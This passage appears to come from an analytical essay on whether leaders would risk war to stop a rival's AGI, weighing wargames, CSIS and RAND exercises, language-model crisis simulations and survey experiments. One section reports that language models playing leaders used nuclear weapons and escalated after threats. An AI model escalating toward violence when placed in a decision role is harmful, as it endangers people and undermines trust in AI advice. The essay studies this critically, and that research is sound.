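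The participants disagreed about q and V in the opening inequality, and the more hawkish ones put both higher. They all had the same briefing, so they must have brought some of these beliefs with them. But the exercise does not show that these beliefs caused their recommendations. Someone who already favoured a hard line on China might have been readier to believe in a lasting advantage. The published takeaways mention actions to counter China's progress but not a military strike, so they are better evidence about support for taking risks in general than about support for war.

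Two other scenarios are less relevant to a rival's AGI. In the ten runs of *Viral Uplift*, 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus that was released accidentally. In the four runs of *Robot Insurgency*, participants' responses depended on whom they blamed for the crisis. Before retaliating for an attack by AI agents, a real president would need to know whether Beijing had ordered it or a Chinese company had lost control of its system.

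### What the rules decide in advance

Intelligence Rising removes much of the doubt a real leader would have. Players know that the top level of AI is possible, that research will lead to it, and that it will change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. They also know that the game will soon end, so they may give little weight to the consequences of a war.

Both effects can be large. In the opening example, the leader put q at 0.4, and the benefit of an attack (q × s × V) was 32. A player who has learned the rules might put q at 0.9, which raises the benefit to 72. Suppose, as before, that an attack brings direct losses of 10 and that a general war would bring losses of 200. The table shows the highest risk of general war at which an attack is still worthwhile, and how that limit changes if a player counts only half the losses from the war.

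| Chance of the feared result (q) | War counted at its full cost | War counted at half its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 62% |

A player subject to both distortions would accept more than five times as much risk as the leader in the opening example, even if the player were not unusually aggressive.

The final turn makes this worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that last-minute agreements often broke down and led to cyber or military conflict in the closing minutes. Teams know when the game is about to end, as real leaders never do, so they can attack on the last turn without having to live through the retaliation, rebuild their economy or face their voters.

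The players' existing concern about AI may matter less than it seems. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams the chance to delay deploying top-level AI. Many players worried about AI safety in their own lives, but no team ever delayed for safety reasons. The pressure to win seems to have overridden their concern. Real officials might feel similar pressure from rivals, voters and investors.

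Games could also underestimate the danger of war. Players do not fear being overthrown or killed, and no general is urging them to attack before it is too late. Participants in a RAND exercise may hesitate to recommend an attack in front of colleagues they want to impress. Nobody has measured how far these effects offset the ones that make players reckless.

### Politicians and officials in other crises

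Some exercises have involved people closer to power, but in a different kind of crisis. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two House committees. Politicians from both parties played the US government in a Taiwan crisis set in the summer of 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

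Such an agent may be useful for practising against familiar tactics. It would be much less reliable at predicting whether Xi would attack an American AGI project, because no past Chinese operation resembles such an attack. The members of Congress would not make the decision for the United States, but their reactions might suggest how much political support a president could expect.

An older exercise provides some evidence about credibility. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a team of Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one led by people and one by AI. The team backed down against the human-led council but attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan, against the AI-led one. The institute suggests that the human-led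 council had signalled more willingness to act aggressively, while the AI's messages showed a preference for minimising confrontation.

This fits the idea that a threat deters only if the other side believes it. But the evidence comes from only one pair of games, and the Chinese players may have reacted as Americans would. Also, players can recognise a determined opponent more easily over Taiwan, where both sides know what an invasion looks like, than over an AI project that may or may not be close to AGI.

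### Language models playing leaders

Researchers can run far more games if language models take all the parts. In one nuclear crisis simulation from 2026, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders. The models used nuclear weapons despite the taboo against them, though they rarely launched large-scale nuclear attacks. Threats led to further escalation more often than they made the other side give in.

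In a game described in War on the Rocks, AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The designers expected escalation because Kenneth Payne and others had found it in earlier simulations, but the two states avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. The models set their own goals in both tests.

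Different models and instructions can therefore produce very different results, so it is hard to treat any of them as typical even of AI. The results are worse evidence about people, because a language model has no family or office to lose and no memory of a real war. The 2026 simulation supported some of Thomas Schelling's ideas about commitment, but a model trained on decades of writing about deterrence, including books and articles about Schelling, might reproduce those ideas whether or not presidents act on them.

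Running the simulation a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of how one model responds to one set of instructions, but it would not add any leaders to the sample. The results would matter more directly if a president or general asked the same model for advice in a crisis.

### Surveys of the public and officials

A survey can reach many more people than a game, but only a specific question will reveal whether they would risk war over AGI. Gallup's July 2026 poll was about AI in general, and asking whether the United States should beat China would not be much more useful.

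Survey experiments on nuclear programmes suggest a better method. In a 2013 experiment, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked British and American adults whether they would support a strike on a country developing nuclear weapons, and randomly varied whether that country was a democracy. Support was more than ten percentage points lower for striking a democracy, mainly because respondents found a democracy less threatening and thought attacking one was less moral. The expected costs of a strike explained little of the difference.

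If the same is true of AI, Americans would support an attack on a Chinese project more readily than one on an equally advanced British project. But the result does not show that they would accept the losses of a war with China. Ordinary citizens also do not see intelligence reports or order attacks, though a president may care what they think.

A similar experiment on AGI could randomly assign officials to read either that China's lead would last for years or that it would last only a few months. A difference in support for an attack between the two groups would then show the effect of the lead's reported length, which Two Moonshots cannot show. The reports would have to leave the technology's effects uncertain and state the risk of nuclear war, or the survey would have the same flaw as a game that settles these questions in advance.

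Finding enough officials would be difficult. Suppose that 20 per cent of those who read about a short lead supported an attack, and 30 per cent of those who read about a long one. The researchers would need about 290 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual statistical standard. With only 119 participants, the number in *Viral Uplift*, split into two groups, support among those who read about a long lead would have to be about 43 per cent for the same chance of detection. The researchers would also have to question participants separately, because people who discuss a crisis together influence each other's answers.
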